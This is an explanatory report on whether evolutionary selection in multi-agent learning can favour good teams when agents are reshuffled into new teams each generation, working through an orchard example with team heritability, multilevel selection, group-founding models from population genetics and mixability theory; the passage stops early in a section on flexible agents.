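# Can selection favour good teams when agent teams are reshuffled every generation?

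## The question: what is inherited when a good team is broken up?

Researchers who want computer programs to work together often evolve them. They keep a population of agents, which are programs that observe a simulated world and choose actions in it. They let the agents play in teams, score the play, and fill the next generation with copies of the agents that did well. In many of these experiments, the researchers draw new teams at random for every match or generation, so they score teams but copy individual agents. Evolutionary biologists have argued for decades over a similar mismatch in nature, where groups of animals or cells prosper or fail together but their members reproduce individually. Most of the theory that applies to evolved agents comes from their work.

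In one cycle of such an experiment, a program might deal 1,000 agents at random into 200 teams of five. Each team plays one game, in which the agents gather apples from an orchard that bears fruit only while someone keeps its water channel clear. The average team gathers 100 apples, or 20 per agent, and the best team gathers 200. The program then creates the next generation of 1,000 agents by copying the current ones in proportion to their scores and making small random changes to some of the copies. It shuffles the new agents and deals them into 200 new teams.

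The best team scored twice the average, so its five members leave about ten copies in total, compared with five for an average team. Those ten copies most likely end up in ten different teams. Even if each member left exactly two copies, the chance that some new team would contain copies of all five is below one in a billion. If the best team won because it happened to have five strong gatherers, much of what made it good is still in the population. But if it won because one agent cleared the channel just when the other four were ready to gather, that arrangement is gone, and it is not obvious what selection has kept.

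### How a population of learning agents evolves

An agent's fitness is the score that decides how many copies it leaves, and mutation is the random change that the program makes to a copy. Matchmaking is the rule that decides who plays with whom. In the orchard, agents are drawn uniformly at random from the whole population, regardless of their parents' teams. "Reshuffling" refers to this random draw throughout this report.

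Modern agents also learn during their lives. Each one is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which reinforcement learning adjusts to increase reward. The learning process has settings called hyperparameters, such as the size of each adjustment. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) combines this kind of learning with evolution. Every member of the population trains for a while, and the program then measures its performance on whatever the experimenter cares about, which need not be the quantity that the learning step improves. Once a member has trained long enough since its last change, the program compares it with the others. If it lags, the program can replace its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better member ("exploit"), perturb the copied hyperparameters ("explore"), and continue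 training. Each member goes through this at its own time, so there are no synchronised generations, and copying across the population is slower than learning within each agent.

The copy receives its parent's trained weights, so unlike biological offspring, it starts with everything its parent learned. This includes any habits the parent formed around its old teammates, although the copy does not receive those teammates.

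Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, used the method to train 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams, here of two players each, try to carry off each other's flag. The program picked new teams for every game. It preferred players of similar skill, but nothing kept a pair together for a second game. It used the team results to rate each agent individually. Every so often it took two agents and estimated from their ratings how a team made up only of copies of one would fare against a team made up only of copies of the other. If the gap was wide enough, the program copied the stronger agent's network, hyperparameters and internal reward scheme (a table that converts game events into the rewards an agent learns from) to the weaker one, occasionally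 shifting the inherited settings up or down by 20 per cent.

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses an arrangement even closer to the orchard. For each episode, it draws five players from a population of 50, in most conditions uniformly at random.

### Three conditions, one of them in doubt

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ from one another, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents' contributions to future generations are correlated with their offspring's. While all three hold, the population evolves. Lewontin noted that the principles specify no mechanism of inheritance, so copying a file of network weights can serve as well as passing on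 genes. He also observed that if "individual" is replaced with "population", the principles describe how one population gains ground on others within a species. They can apply to teams too, if teams meet the same three conditions.

The orchard teams easily meet the first condition. Suppose one agent in five is a clearer, meaning it spends its time on the channel. Random dealing then leaves about a third of the teams without a clearer, while roughly one in seventeen gets three or more. These teams bring in different harvests, and their members leave different numbers of copies, so for now the teams appear to meet the second condition too.

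The third is the problem, because measuring a correlation between parent teams and offspring teams requires knowing which new team descends from which old one. If all the old teams had done equally well, about 95 in every 100 new teams would draw their five members from five different parent teams, one from each. This doesn't necessarily mean that teams have no heredity.

It doesn't follow, because the trait has to be heritable but fitness itself does not. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith made this correction to Lewontin's list in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007). Suppose that tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and that height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects how many offspring individuals have. Godfrey-Smith also argued that the resemblance needed is comparative: given the other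 conditions, it is enough that parents and offspring are more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. No fixed degree of likeness, short of perfect copying, is sufficient in every case.

We can test this in the orchard by choosing a trait of the whole team, such as its number of clearers, and checking whether a new team is more like one of the teams that supplied its members than like an old team picked at random. If it is, on average, then the trait has some team heredity. Sharing one member in five could well be enough to pass this test. But a faint resemblance means a slow response to selection, and there is no reason to expect the same result for every trait. A copied clearer is still a clearer in any team, whereas a single member takes along very little of a division of labour among five particular agents.

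This problem arises only when teams are mixed. If all five members are copies of a single agent, cloning that agent five times reproduces the team exactly. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, reported that most studies of their time used such "genetically homogeneous" teams and selected on team performance. They compared these with mixed teams in a simulated foraging task, selecting on either individual or team performance, and found that the best combination of team composition and level of selection depended on how much cooperation the task required. Uniform teams are therefore not always the best choice, even though they can be reproduced exactly, and experimenters sometimes have reason to use mixed ones.

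### Counting agents and counting teams

Whether the orchard teams meet the second condition depends on what counts as a team's reproduction. The term "group selection" has covered two different ways of counting this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) quotes the biologists Damuth and Heisler, who in 1988 blamed "needless controversy" on the failure to distinguish the different goals of such research. They called these two ways multilevel selection 1 and 2 (MLS1 and MLS2).

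In MLS1 one counts offspring individuals, and the group matters because belonging to one group rather than another can change how many offspring an individual leaves. In the orchard, a member of the best team leaves two copies on average, compared with one for a member of an average team. Part of that difference may come from having a clearer on the team, which raises everyone's harvest. A team needs to last only long enough to affect its members' scores, so MLS1 can continue even if the program reshuffles teams after every game.

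In MLS2, a group's fitness is its tendency to found offspring groups or to escape extinction. No team in the orchard founds another, so all teams have the same fitness and there can be no selection among them. Crediting a team with a fifth of a new team for each copy it places would only divide the MLS1 count by five, so that the best team's ten copies counted as two teams. To produce MLS2, the program would have to change its last step, for example by copying all five members of the best team together as a new team and deleting a poor team to make room.

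Some recent systems retain information about teams or keep the teams themselves. *EVOCHAMBER* (2026) picks three agents from a pool for each task, choosing each for a role rather than at random, and then updates them individually. No team survives, but a shared store records which kind of team used which way of working and how it turned out. *EvoTeam* (2026) keeps its teams. Each team carries forward its own roster and rules of interaction, which change with experience, while skills stay with the individual agents, who can take them to other teams. However, these teams persist and improve more than they multiply, and MLS2 in the full sense needs teams that differ in how many daughter teams they leave.

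Philosophers of biology have a further pair of terms that fits the orchard well. An interactor is an entity that meets its environment as a cohesive whole, with the result that some things get copied more than others. A replicator is an entity that passes on its structure in copying. The agent is plainly the replicator here. A team can be an interactor without being a replicator, and a reshuffled team is at best exactly that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry names as the most common error in reading models of this kind the step from "this is an interactor" to "this has adaptations of its own". Evidence that team composition affects copying is therefore not yet evidence that selection has built anything at the level of the team. (Whether selection in reshuffled teams deserves the name "group selection" at all is a separate dispute.)

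### Whose score decides

In the cycle, "in proportion to its score" can mean two things. Under individual credit, the program scores an agent for reproduction by its own return, which here is the number of apples it picked. Under team credit, the program scores the agent by its whole team's return. Suppose the best team's 200 apples were picked as follows, with the fifth agent at the channel the whole time.

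| Agent | Apples picked | Expected copies, individual credit | Expected copies, team credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatherer A | 70 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Gatherer B | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| Gatherer C | 50 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Gatherer D | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Clearer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole team | 200 | 10 | 10 |

The team leaves ten copies under both individual and team credit. Individual credit gives none of them to the clearer, even though there would have been few apples to pick without it. Under team credit, the clearer gets as many copies as anyone else, but Gatherer D, who did little, also gets twice as many as it would under individual credit.

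Experimenters like team credit because of the effect in the second-to-last row, but they worry about cases like Gatherer D. When a team does well, its total does not show which member was responsible. *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity to Coevolve Cooperative Agent* (2017) describes a common remedy, which is to try each agent in several random teams. A poor agent may land among good teammates once, but it is unlikely to do so every time. However, averaging over many random teams removes the effect of any special fit between an agent and one particular set of partners along with the effect of luck, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to select good combinations.

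Team credit changes how many copies each agent leaves, but it doesn't change the reshuffling. The clearer's two copies still join strangers, and the best team still has no successor, so team credit is not selection of teams, though the two are easy to confuse. In Capture the Flag, agents were copied according to their teams' wins, which is team credit, but the copies counted were still of individual agents. An experiment can also combine individual and team credit. Wang and colleagues scored the part of an agent that chooses actions by the agent's own return, and the part that computes its internal rewards by the whole group's return.

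Given the rules of the orchard, we can ask four questions about what selection can do there. First, if we know one team's traits, how much better than chance can we predict the traits of the new teams that contain copies of its members, and for which traits does the prediction fail? Second, can clearers spread if clearing means fewer copies of themselves and more copies of teammates whom their own descendants will probably never meet? Third, when an experiment of this design ends with agents that help one another, which part of the agent did the program copy, and whose score determined the copying? Fourth, how much of a team would the program have to keep together, and for how long, before a good team began to have successors of its own?

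## How far a new team resembles the teams its members came from

A team trait is easiest to follow through a reshuffle when it is the average of the members' individual values. Suppose for now that the orchard's water channel stays clear without being cleaned, and that each agent picks the same number of apples whoever it plays with. Agents pick 20 apples on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so the variance of the agents' values, V, is 25. A team's value is the mean number of apples its members pick. Geneticists call such a trait additive, because each member adds its share regardless of the others.

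Three more assumptions simplify the calculation. Copies are exact. The population is so large that the members of a new team almost always come from different parent teams. The program uses team credit, so all members of a team leave the same expected number of copies. Results below without a cited source follow from these assumptions by arithmetic.

### One parent team, or all five

Teams differ by chance alone, but much less than agents do. The team mean divides each member's deviation from 20 by the team size, n, so each member contributes V/n² to the variance of team means. The n members are independent, so their contributions add up to V/n. With n = 5, the variance is 25/5 = 5, and the standard deviation is 2.2 apples, compared with 5 for individual agents.

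Suppose an old team averaged 25 apples per agent, and a new team of five contains a copy of one of its members. We don't know which member was copied, so our best guess for the copy is 25. The other four agents came from elsewhere, so our best guess for each is the population average of 20. We therefore expect the new team to average (25 + 4 × 20)/5 = 21. If the old team had averaged 15, we would expect the new one to average 19. In general, the new team's expected difference from the population average is a fifth of the old team's difference.

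That fifth is the slope of a regression line, the straight line that best predicts a new team's trait from the trait of its parent team or teams. Team heritability here means this slope. For a single parent team and full reshuffling, it is 1/n. Bourrat (2019), in *Evolutionary transitions in heritability and individuality*, derives the same slope for what he calls particles and collectives. His general formula is (1 − f)/n + f, where f is 0 if particles mix at random and 1 if each new collective draws all its particles from one parent. (The constant term in his equations has the wrong sign, but this doesn't affect the slope.) Values of f between 0 and 1 describe partly retained teams.

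A slope of 0.2 passes the test from the previous section, because the new team resembles its parent more than it resembles an old team picked at random. But it is almost useless for prediction, since it accounts for only 1/n², or 4 per cent, of the variance among new teams. Someone who knew nothing about a new team's parents would guess 20 apples and typically be off by 2.24, and knowing one parent team would reduce that error only to 2.19.

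Suppose instead that we know all five parent teams. Our best guess for each member of the new team is the average of the team it came from, so our best guess for the new team is the average of those five averages. If the parent teams together averaged one apple above the population, we expect the new team to be one apple above it too, so the slope is 1. This guess is right on average but imprecise, because each member may have been the best or worst of its parent team. The mean of five parent teams has a variance of V/n², or 1, while new teams have a variance of 5, so knowing all five parent teams explains only a fifth of the variance among new teams.

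| What we know about the new team | Slope | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| One of its five parent teams | 0.2 | 4% |
| The average of all five parent teams | 1 | 20% |
| Its only parent team, which the program copied whole | 1 | 100% |

New teams resemble their members' former teams only loosely, as the number of clearers shows. Suppose again that one agent in five is a clearer. A team with three clearers is unusual, yet the new teams that receive one of its members average only 1.4 clearers, compared with 0.8 for those that receive a member of a team with none. Bourrat also gives a formula for how much the offspring of one collective vary among themselves. (He presents it as the variance of the share of a given type, but it is the variance of the number.) For the team with three clearers, the variance is 0.88, so the new teams that receive its members differ from each other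 slightly more than new teams in general, for which the variance is 0.80.

### Why the response to selection is not a fifth

At least for additive traits, a one-parent slope of 0.2 does not mean that reshuffling loses four fifths of the gain from selection among teams.

Breeders predict the result of selection from R = h²S, where the selection differential S is the amount by which the chosen parents exceed the population mean, the response R is the amount by which the next generation exceeds that mean, and h² is the heritability. Walsh (2016) derives the equation for two-parent species by starting from the regression of offspring on the average of both parents, then averaging over all the selected couples. The same derivation applies to an orchard team, which has five parents, with h² replaced by the slope of the regression on the average of all five. That slope is 1, so R = S.

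If the program keeps the best 40 of the 200 teams and copies every member five times, the population returns to 1,000. With roughly bell-shaped values, the 40 chosen teams average about 23.1 apples per agent, so S is 3.1. The copies have the same average, and dealing them into new teams changes nobody's value, so the new teams also average about 23.1. Each new team gets only a fifth of any one chosen team's advantage, but its members come from five chosen teams, so on average their contributions add up to the full 3.1.

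In *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, Frank (2012) makes the point more generally by splitting any evolutionary change into a part due to selection and a part due to transmission, meaning any difference between ancestors and their descendants. Mixing that shifts traits up as often as down makes descendants less like their ancestors but doesn't change the direction in which the average moves. The split also holds however the descendants are grouped. Under team credit, a team's copies have the same average as the team had, so transmission contributes nothing and the whole change is S.

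Random grouping does limit S. Team means have a standard deviation of √(V/n), so even the best fifth of teams are not very far above the rest. If the program could record how many apples each agent picked and kept the best fifth of agents, S would be about 7 apples instead of 3.1. The figures differ by a factor of √5 because team selection averages a strong agent's score with those of four random teammates.

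Livestock breeders face the same problem with animals in shared pens. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* gives the accuracy of choosing whole groups as [(n − 1)r + 1]σ/(nσ_g), where n is the group size, r is the relatedness of group members, σ is the standard deviation of the animals' heritable effects on the group, and σ_g is the standard deviation of the group averages. For unrelated members and an exactly copied additive trait, this reduces to 1/√n, or 0.45 for teams of five. Full siblings (r = 0.5) would raise it to 0.77, and clones to 1, since a team of clones has the same value as any one of its members. According to the review, group selection is efficient only when group members are sufficiently related, but choosing groups of relatives means choosing between families, which increases inbreeding.

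An experimenter with reshuffled teams can also raise the accuracy by scoring each agent in several random teams, as some experiments already do, though this requires more games per generation. Under the assumptions made here, the accuracy with m separate teams per agent is 1/√(1 + (n − 1)/m). Using four teams instead of one raises it from 0.45 to 0.71, and using sixteen raises it to 0.89.

### When reshuffling overtakes intact teams

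For an additive trait without mutation, intact teams do much worse in the long run than reshuffled teams, even though a team that the program copies whole resembles its parent perfectly. This is true even if one round of selection gives the same response with or without reshuffling.

If the program only copies whole teams, no new team can appear, and selection can at most fill the population with copies of the best starting team. The best of 200 random teams is about 2.7 team standard deviations above the mean. That equals only 1.2 standard deviations of member value, which puts the team at 26.1 apples per agent. With reshuffling, selection can at most fill the population with copies of the best single agent. The best of 1,000 agents is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, which puts it at 36.2 apples.

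The two arrangements soon produce different results. In the table below, the program keeps the best 40 of 200 teams in every round, as before, and either copies them whole or copies their members and reshuffles them into new teams. The figures are approximate because they assume that values stay roughly bell-shaped.

| Average apples per agent | Intact teams | Reshuffled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 |
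| After round 1 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| After round 2 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| After round 3 | 25.9 | 28.6 |
| Upper limit | 26.1 | 36.2 |

Only 5 of the total variance of 25 lies between teams. The other 20 lies between teammates, where a program that compares whole teams can't act on it. The first round of selection uses up most of the 5 and leaves the 20 unchanged. If teams stay intact, selection can never use the 20, because an excellent picker with four mediocre teammates remains with them in every copy. Reshuffling redistributes all the remaining variation, and about a fifth of it ends up between teams, where the next round of selection can act on it.

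In breeding, too, gains pass stably to later generations and accumulate, as LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* explains. After t generations, the mean has moved by t times h²S, provided h² and S stay constant. In the orchard, S shrinks because nothing replaces the variation that selection removes, so each round adds a little less than the one before (3.1 apples, then 2.9, then 2.6).

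Many runs cannot reach the upper limit of 36.2 apples, because the best agent in the first generation survives only if its team is in the top 40. That requires a team average of about 21.9 apples. With four average teammates, the team would average 23.2 and qualify easily. But about one time in four, the teammates average less than about 18.3 apples, and the whole team is eliminated, including the best agent. Intact copying carries no such risk, because the best team is by definition in the top 40.

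Mutation would remove the fixed ceiling for both arrangements, but intact teams would still be at a disadvantage because improvements that arise in different teams could not be combined. All of this assumes that a good picker is good whoever its teammates are. Where that is false, intact teams can do better than reshuffled ones.

### Groups founded from one parent or from many

Population geneticists studied how new groups form when they modelled species whose local populations keep dying out. Slatkin (1977), in *Gene Flow and Genetic Drift in a Species Subject to Frequent Local Extinctions*, modelled a large set of populations in which some die out every generation and small groups of k colonists refill the empty sites. He defined two extremes for where the colonists come from. In the "migrant pool" model, each group is a random sample from all the populations. In the "propagule pool" model,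 all members of a group come from the same population.

Slatkin tracked the frequency x of one variant of a gene. In the migrant pool, the variance of that frequency among newly founded populations is x(1 − x)/2k. This is V/n in other symbols: x(1 − x) is the variance of a single gene copy, and k colonists with two copies each carry 2k of them. The orchard's reshuffle is therefore a migrant pool in its pure form, with every team dying out in every generation. In the propagule pool, the same sampling variance comes on top of most of the variance that already existed among the parent populations, since each new population starts out from its own parent's frequency. (One sentence in the paper has the comparison the wrong way round, but the equations and the explanation that follows it are clear.)

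His equation also applies to apples. Suppose each new team consists of five random copies drawn from a single old team, with no selection. After the first deal, the variance among teams is 5. One generation later it is (1 − 1/5) × 5 + 5 = 9, then 12.2, and it continues to rise towards 25. Drawing five copies from five members usually duplicates some members and misses others, so teams become more uniform inside and more different from one another. Eventually, each team consists of copies of one ancestor. Under reshuffling, the variance among teams starts again from V/n every generation.

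A larger variance among groups means a larger S. With a variance of 9, keeping the best fifth of teams would give an S of about 4.2 apples instead of 3.1. Slatkin left selection out of his model, but Slatkin and Wade (1978) included it in *Group selection on a quantitative character* and compared the two kinds of pool. They found that the propagule pool maintains much more variance between populations, which can make group selection more effective. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* fits this result. It lists the most favourable conditions for group selection as small groups of close relatives that rarely exchange migrants, where survivors from failed groups do not breed in new ones. Small group size and close kinship both increase the differences among group means, and rare migration lets those differences build up.

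The propagule pool can also exceed the limit of 26.1 apples, which applies only to exact copies of whole teams. If the five founders are drawn at random from one parent team, a line of teams can gradually become five copies of its best member. Descent from a single parent team therefore doesn't prevent progress on an additive trait, as long as the line's composition can change.

### Which slope deserves the name

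The orchard trait has a team heritability of 0.2 when measured against one parent team and 1 when measured against all five, and biologists have not agreed which number to call heritability. Visscher (2008) notes that even for individuals, the word causes confusion because it has a loose everyday sense as well as technical ones. For groups, it is also unclear how many parents to count.

Slatkin titled a 1981 paper "Populational heritability", and Michael Wade and the philosopher James Griesemer later measured a quantity they called by the same name in flour beetles. Their experiments recreated one stage of a theory by the geneticist Sewall Wright. Wade (2013), in *Phase III of Wright's Shifting Balance Process and the variance among demes in migration rate*, describes this stage as selection among local populations, or demes, through migration out of fitter demes and into less fit ones. Wade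 and Griesemer (1998), in *Populational Heritability*, set up parent demes of high, intermediate and low mean fitness and moved varying numbers of beetles from fitter demes to less fit ones, and also in the reverse direction. They then regressed the means of the offspring demes on the weighted means of the parent demes (Griesemer and Wade 2000, *Populational heritability*).

The definition uses weights because a deme could receive few or many migrants, so its parents did not all count equally. In the orchard, each parent team supplies one member in five, so the weights are equal and the beetle definition gives the slope on the average of all the parent teams, which is 1. The beetle definition has no equivalent of the one-parent slope of 0.2. The orchard's slope follows from the assumption of exact copying, but beetles mate and compete, so the slope for their mean fitness has to be measured.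 Griesemer and Wade also lay out the inheritance of group means in a Punnett square, the grid used to list the possible offspring of a cross, in order to separate the inheritance of group traits from selection among groups. Wright's theory combines the two in this stage.

*How to Read 'Heritability' in the Recipe Approach to Natural Selection* (Bourrat, 2014) quotes a definition by the philosopher Samir Okasha, which also uses a regression of average offspring character on parental character. When reproduction is sexual, Okasha replaces the single parent's character with the average of both parents'. In his 2019 paper, Bourrat extends this to any number of parents by multiplying the slope on one parent collective by the number of parent collectives each offspring has. The result is 1 with five parents (5 × 0.2), with one parent (1 × 1), and for any degree of mixing in between.

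Bourrat concludes that, for an additive trait, group heritability of this kind doesn't show whether a group is an evolutionary individual, because it simply equals the heritability of the members. A team assembled at random scores as high as one that the program copies whole. He suggests measuring how much a group's offspring vary around their average, and treating low variance as one dimension of individuality. The orchard teams do badly by that measure, as the team with three clearers showed.

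His argument is a good reason to keep both slopes. The slope on all the parents predicts how the population will respond to selection, and putting 0.2 into the breeder's equation instead would give a fifth of the correct response. But predicting whether a particular good team will have successors that resemble it requires the one-parent slope and the share of variance it explains, and both are low for reshuffled teams.

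Both slopes also depend on who sets the rules for forming groups. Lean, Doolittle and Bielawski (2022), in *Community-level evolutionary processes*, argue that researchers who study selection on whole communities of species often conflate inheritance with heritability. They add that the existing experiments impose inheritance through their design, which makes them weak evidence for community-level selection in nature. In the orchard program, the rule for dealing out copies likewise fixes the slopes. This is convenient for an engineer, who can choose how closely new teams resemble old ones.

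### Teams that simply carry on

All these definitions compare parents with offspring. A program might also keep some teams unchanged in the next generation. These teams perfectly resemble their earlier selves, but it is debatable whether that should count towards heritability.

In his 2014 paper, Bourrat argues that it should. He starts from a puzzle by another philosopher, Earnshaw-Whyte. Individuals of types A and B each produce one offspring per time step. The offspring is equally likely to be of either type, whatever its parent was, so parents and offspring don't resemble each other at all. But 70 per cent of the As survive each step, and only 30 per cent of the Bs. By the usual three conditions, nothing should evolve without heritability. Yet when Bourrat simulated the case with 5,000 individuals, half of each type, the As rose to a little over 60 per cent within about seven steps and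 stayed there.

Earnshaw-Whyte concluded that the three conditions could not be fixed. Bourrat proposes to fix them by comparing the population at one time with everything present at a later time, including survivors. He calls the result temporal heritability and divides it into a generational part (the usual resemblance between parents and offspring) and a persistence part (the resemblance of survivors to their earlier selves). In the puzzle, the generational part is zero, so all the temporal heritability comes from persistence. He points out that the equations of evolutionary change already cover selection through survival, so a definition that ignores survivors will sometimes give wrong predictions.

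A program that kept its best teams running and never founded a new one would have high temporal heritability, even though none of its teams had descendants. To learn whether good teams have successors, one has to report persistence separately. In the orchard, every team dissolves after one game, so persistence is zero and the problem doesn't arise. In Capture the Flag, most agents persisted in Bourrat's sense from one game to the next, but their teams did not.

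## Team traits that depend on who is combined with whom

A strong picker raises the harvest of any team it joins, so reshuffling does little harm to additive traits. Other agents help only certain partners. For example, a clearer helps four gatherers a great deal but doesn't help four other clearers.

Under team credit, if the teams containing a certain type score on average 10 per cent above the mean for all teams, that type becomes 10 per cent more common. This difference is the type's average effect. The program then shuffles the copies, so the chance of any given combination in a new team depends only on how common each type is, not on which types were teammates before. A combination can therefore affect the next generation only through the average effects of the types in it.

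In the three cases below, each agent has a fixed type, there is no mutation, and each team either succeeds or fails. Failed teams leave no copies. As before, results without a cited source follow from arithmetic.

### Two gates

Suppose the orchard's fruit goes into crates that take two agents to lift, and the program deals 1,000 agents into 500 pairs. Some agents always take fruit to the north gate, and the rest always to the south gate. A pair succeeds if both members go to the same gate.

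If half the agents use each gate, about 125 pairs meet in the north, 125 meet in the south, and 250 fail. Selection among teams is strong, since half the pairs leave no offspring and the other half leave twice their number. But the successful pairs contain as many north agents as south agents, so the next generation is also evenly split and half of its pairs fail. Because neither type has an average effect, knowing that an agent's parent pair succeeded doesn't help us predict whether its new pair will. Team heritability is therefore zero, compared with 0.5 for an additive trait in pairs.

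This balance doesn't last. If the program draws copies at random, the number of north agents typically shifts by about 16 in a generation. Suppose it reaches 520. A north agent then finds a matching partner 52 per cent of the time and a south agent 48 per cent, so north agents leave more copies. Their share rises to 54 per cent in the next generation, then to 58, 65, 78, 93 and 99. By then almost all pairs succeed, but the gate they use was determined by the initial random shift.

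The population can also settle on the worse gate by chance. Suppose the south gate is closer to the store, so a pair that meets there scores 2 instead of 1. If 70 per cent of agents go north, a north agent scores 0.7 on average and a south agent 0.6 (twice 0.3). The north habit takes over, and every pair ends up scoring 1 when it could have scored 2. The south habit wins only if it starts with more than a third of the population. If the program copied pairs whole, each pair that meets in the south would leave twice as many copies as a pair that meets in the north. The southern pairs would start at 9 per cent of all pairs, outnumber the northern pairs after three rounds and eventually replace them.

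### One clearer and one gatherer

In the second case, a pair needs one clearer and one gatherer, because two clearers pick nothing and two gatherers soon run out of things to pick. Every successful pair contains one agent of each type, so after one round of selection half the population are clearers, whatever their share was before. When agents are then paired at random, half the pairs are mixed and the other half fail, and the same happens in every later generation.

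Chance helped the pairs at the gates, but it can't help here. If clearers drift up to 52 per cent, a clearer is less likely to be paired with a gatherer than a gatherer is with a clearer, so selection removes the excess. Milder scoring, which lets failed pairs leave a few copies, only slows the return to equal numbers. The population always contains working pairs, though. If the program copied pairs whole, the mixed ones would fill the population after one round, and every pair would succeed.

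### Five different roles

The mismatch gets worse in larger teams. Suppose a team of five succeeds only if its members fill five different roles, and the population has equal numbers of five types, one for each role. If teams are formed at random, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely ways to fill the five places, and 5! = 120 of them use every type once. So only about 3.8 per cent of teams have all five types.

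The chance of a complete team is 120 times the product of the five types' shares, so it is highest when the shares are equal. Selection also keeps the shares equal, because complete teams contain the five types in equal numbers.

After reshuffling, an agent from a complete team is no more likely than any other agent to be in a complete team. Its four new teammates must be of the four other types, which has a probability of 4!/5⁴, again 3.8 per cent. If the program copied the eight complete teams whole, all 200 teams would be complete after one round. The share of reshuffled teams that are complete is 22 per cent with three roles and only 0.24 per cent with eight.

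A more lenient score, such as one point for each role filled, gives the average random team 3.4 points out of five. Selection still can't raise that average when all types are equally common, because every type then has the same average score.

### Dawkins's rowing crews

Richard Dawkins used a similar thought experiment in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), with oarsmen standing for genes and boats for bodies. A coach wants to assemble the best crew from candidates who each specialise in one position in the boat. Every day he shuffles the candidates for each position at random to form new crews, then races the crews against each other. A strong oarsman sometimes loses because of weak crewmates or a bad wind, but over several weeks the best oarsmen win more often than the others, and the coach keeps them.

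This version matches the additive case, since a strong oarsman helps any boat. It also avoids the problem of the five roles, because the coach shuffles bow candidates only among bow seats, so every boat gets a full set of specialists.

Dawkins later supposes that the crew must coordinate by talking, and that some candidates speak only English and others only German. Neither group rows better, but mixed crews tend to lose. The coach doesn't notice this and keeps crediting individuals for wins. If most of the pool speaks English, a German speaker tends to make his boat lose, so the coach gradually drops the German speakers. The reverse happens if most of the pool speaks German. Dawkins points out that the coach is still selecting individuals, whose success depends on who else is in the pool, even though he appears to be selecting whole language groups.

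The language version works like the case of the two gates, but with larger teams. Dawkins made the two groups equally good, but an English-speaking majority could also drive out German speakers whose crews were somewhat faster, just as the north habit drove out the better south one. Neither version matches the clearer and the gatherer, where being in the minority is an advantage. To match that case, some oarsmen would have to row only on the left side of the boat and others only on the right, with the coach filling all the seats from a single pool.

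### Selection for good mixers

Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes roughly as the coach reshuffles oarsmen. *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution* (Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2008) examines what selection favours when sex keeps breaking up good combinations. It defines mixability as a measure of how well a variant of a gene performs across different combinations.

In the simplest version of their model, each individual has two genes, A and B, and each gene comes in several variants. Every combination of variants has a fitness. As *Computational Theories of Sex and Recombination* (2021) sets out the model, the next generation's frequency of the combination AᵢBⱼ is

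(1 − r) × (share of AᵢBⱼ after selection) + r × (share of Aᵢ after selection) × (share of Bⱼ after selection).

The recombination rate r is the proportion of offspring whose two genes come from separate random draws. It is 0 in asexual reproduction and at most ½ in sexual reproduction. Fully reshuffling agent pairs would correspond to r = 1, which leaves only the second term, so combinations of agents break up even faster than combinations of genes.

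The Simons Foundation's *Why Sex?* (2010) illustrates the result with three variants of each gene. The last column of this table, added here, gives each A variant's average over the three partners.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| A2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 4.0 |
| A3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.7 |

The best combinations, A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, score 7 and take over when there is no sex. With sex, A3 and B3 take over because they do fairly well with every partner, although together they score only 6. If the variants start in equal numbers and are fully reshuffled every generation, A3's share rises from 33 per cent to about 85 per cent in ten generations. Once A3 and B3 have taken over, a lone A1 paired with B3 scores 4 while A3 scores 6, so the population can't reach a score of 7 by changing one gene at a time.

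In numerical runs, Livnat and colleagues found that this preference for good mixers is highly robust and operates before the population settles, during what they call the evolutionary transient. Their original measure gives all combinations equal weight, which can mislead. At the gates, the south habit has twice the unweighted average of the north habit, yet it loses when 70 per cent of agents go north. In a later review, *Sex as an Algorithm* (2016), Livnat and Papadimitriou call an average weighted by how common each combination is "more natural". The weighted average is also the one that determines an agent's average effect in the orchard.

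The Simons Foundation article reports that sex raised average fitness less than asexual reproduction did in these simulations. This seems to contradict the additive result, where reshuffled teams overtook intact ones. The difference arises partly because a very large population can contain every combination from the start, so sex cannot create new ones, whereas 200 orchard teams contain only a tiny fraction of the possible line-ups. The biologist Sean Rice adds in the article that sex may also help by producing new combinations faster than mutation can.

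Mixability suggests how far experimenters can trust an agent's record with a few partners. Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020), in *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, simulated populations of 2,000 individuals with 16 genes, each in two variants. One generation tried about 4 per cent of the 65,536 possible combinations. When one variant was about 1 per cent better than its rival across all possible combinations, it became more common relative to the rival in 58 per cent of trials, only a little better than chance. When it was at least 8 per cent better, and the researchers had removed the chance variation in who reproduced, it did so in 98 to 100 per cent of trials. Random partners are a fair sample of the partners an agent has not met, but a small average advantage can easily fail to show in a single generation.

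Reshuffling may even make team traits more additive over time. Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues argued in *Sex, mixability, and modularity* (2010) that sex is the reason genes have separate effects on fitness. If the same holds for agents, reshuffling over many generations should produce agents whose value depends less on their partners.

### Agents that take the missing role

Clearers and gatherers fail when reshuffled only because each can do just one job. Suppose a mutation produces a flexible agent that looks at what its partner is doing and takes the other role. This agent succeeds with any clearer or gatherer, while the fixed types succeed half the time. The mutation therefore has a positive average effect and spreads.

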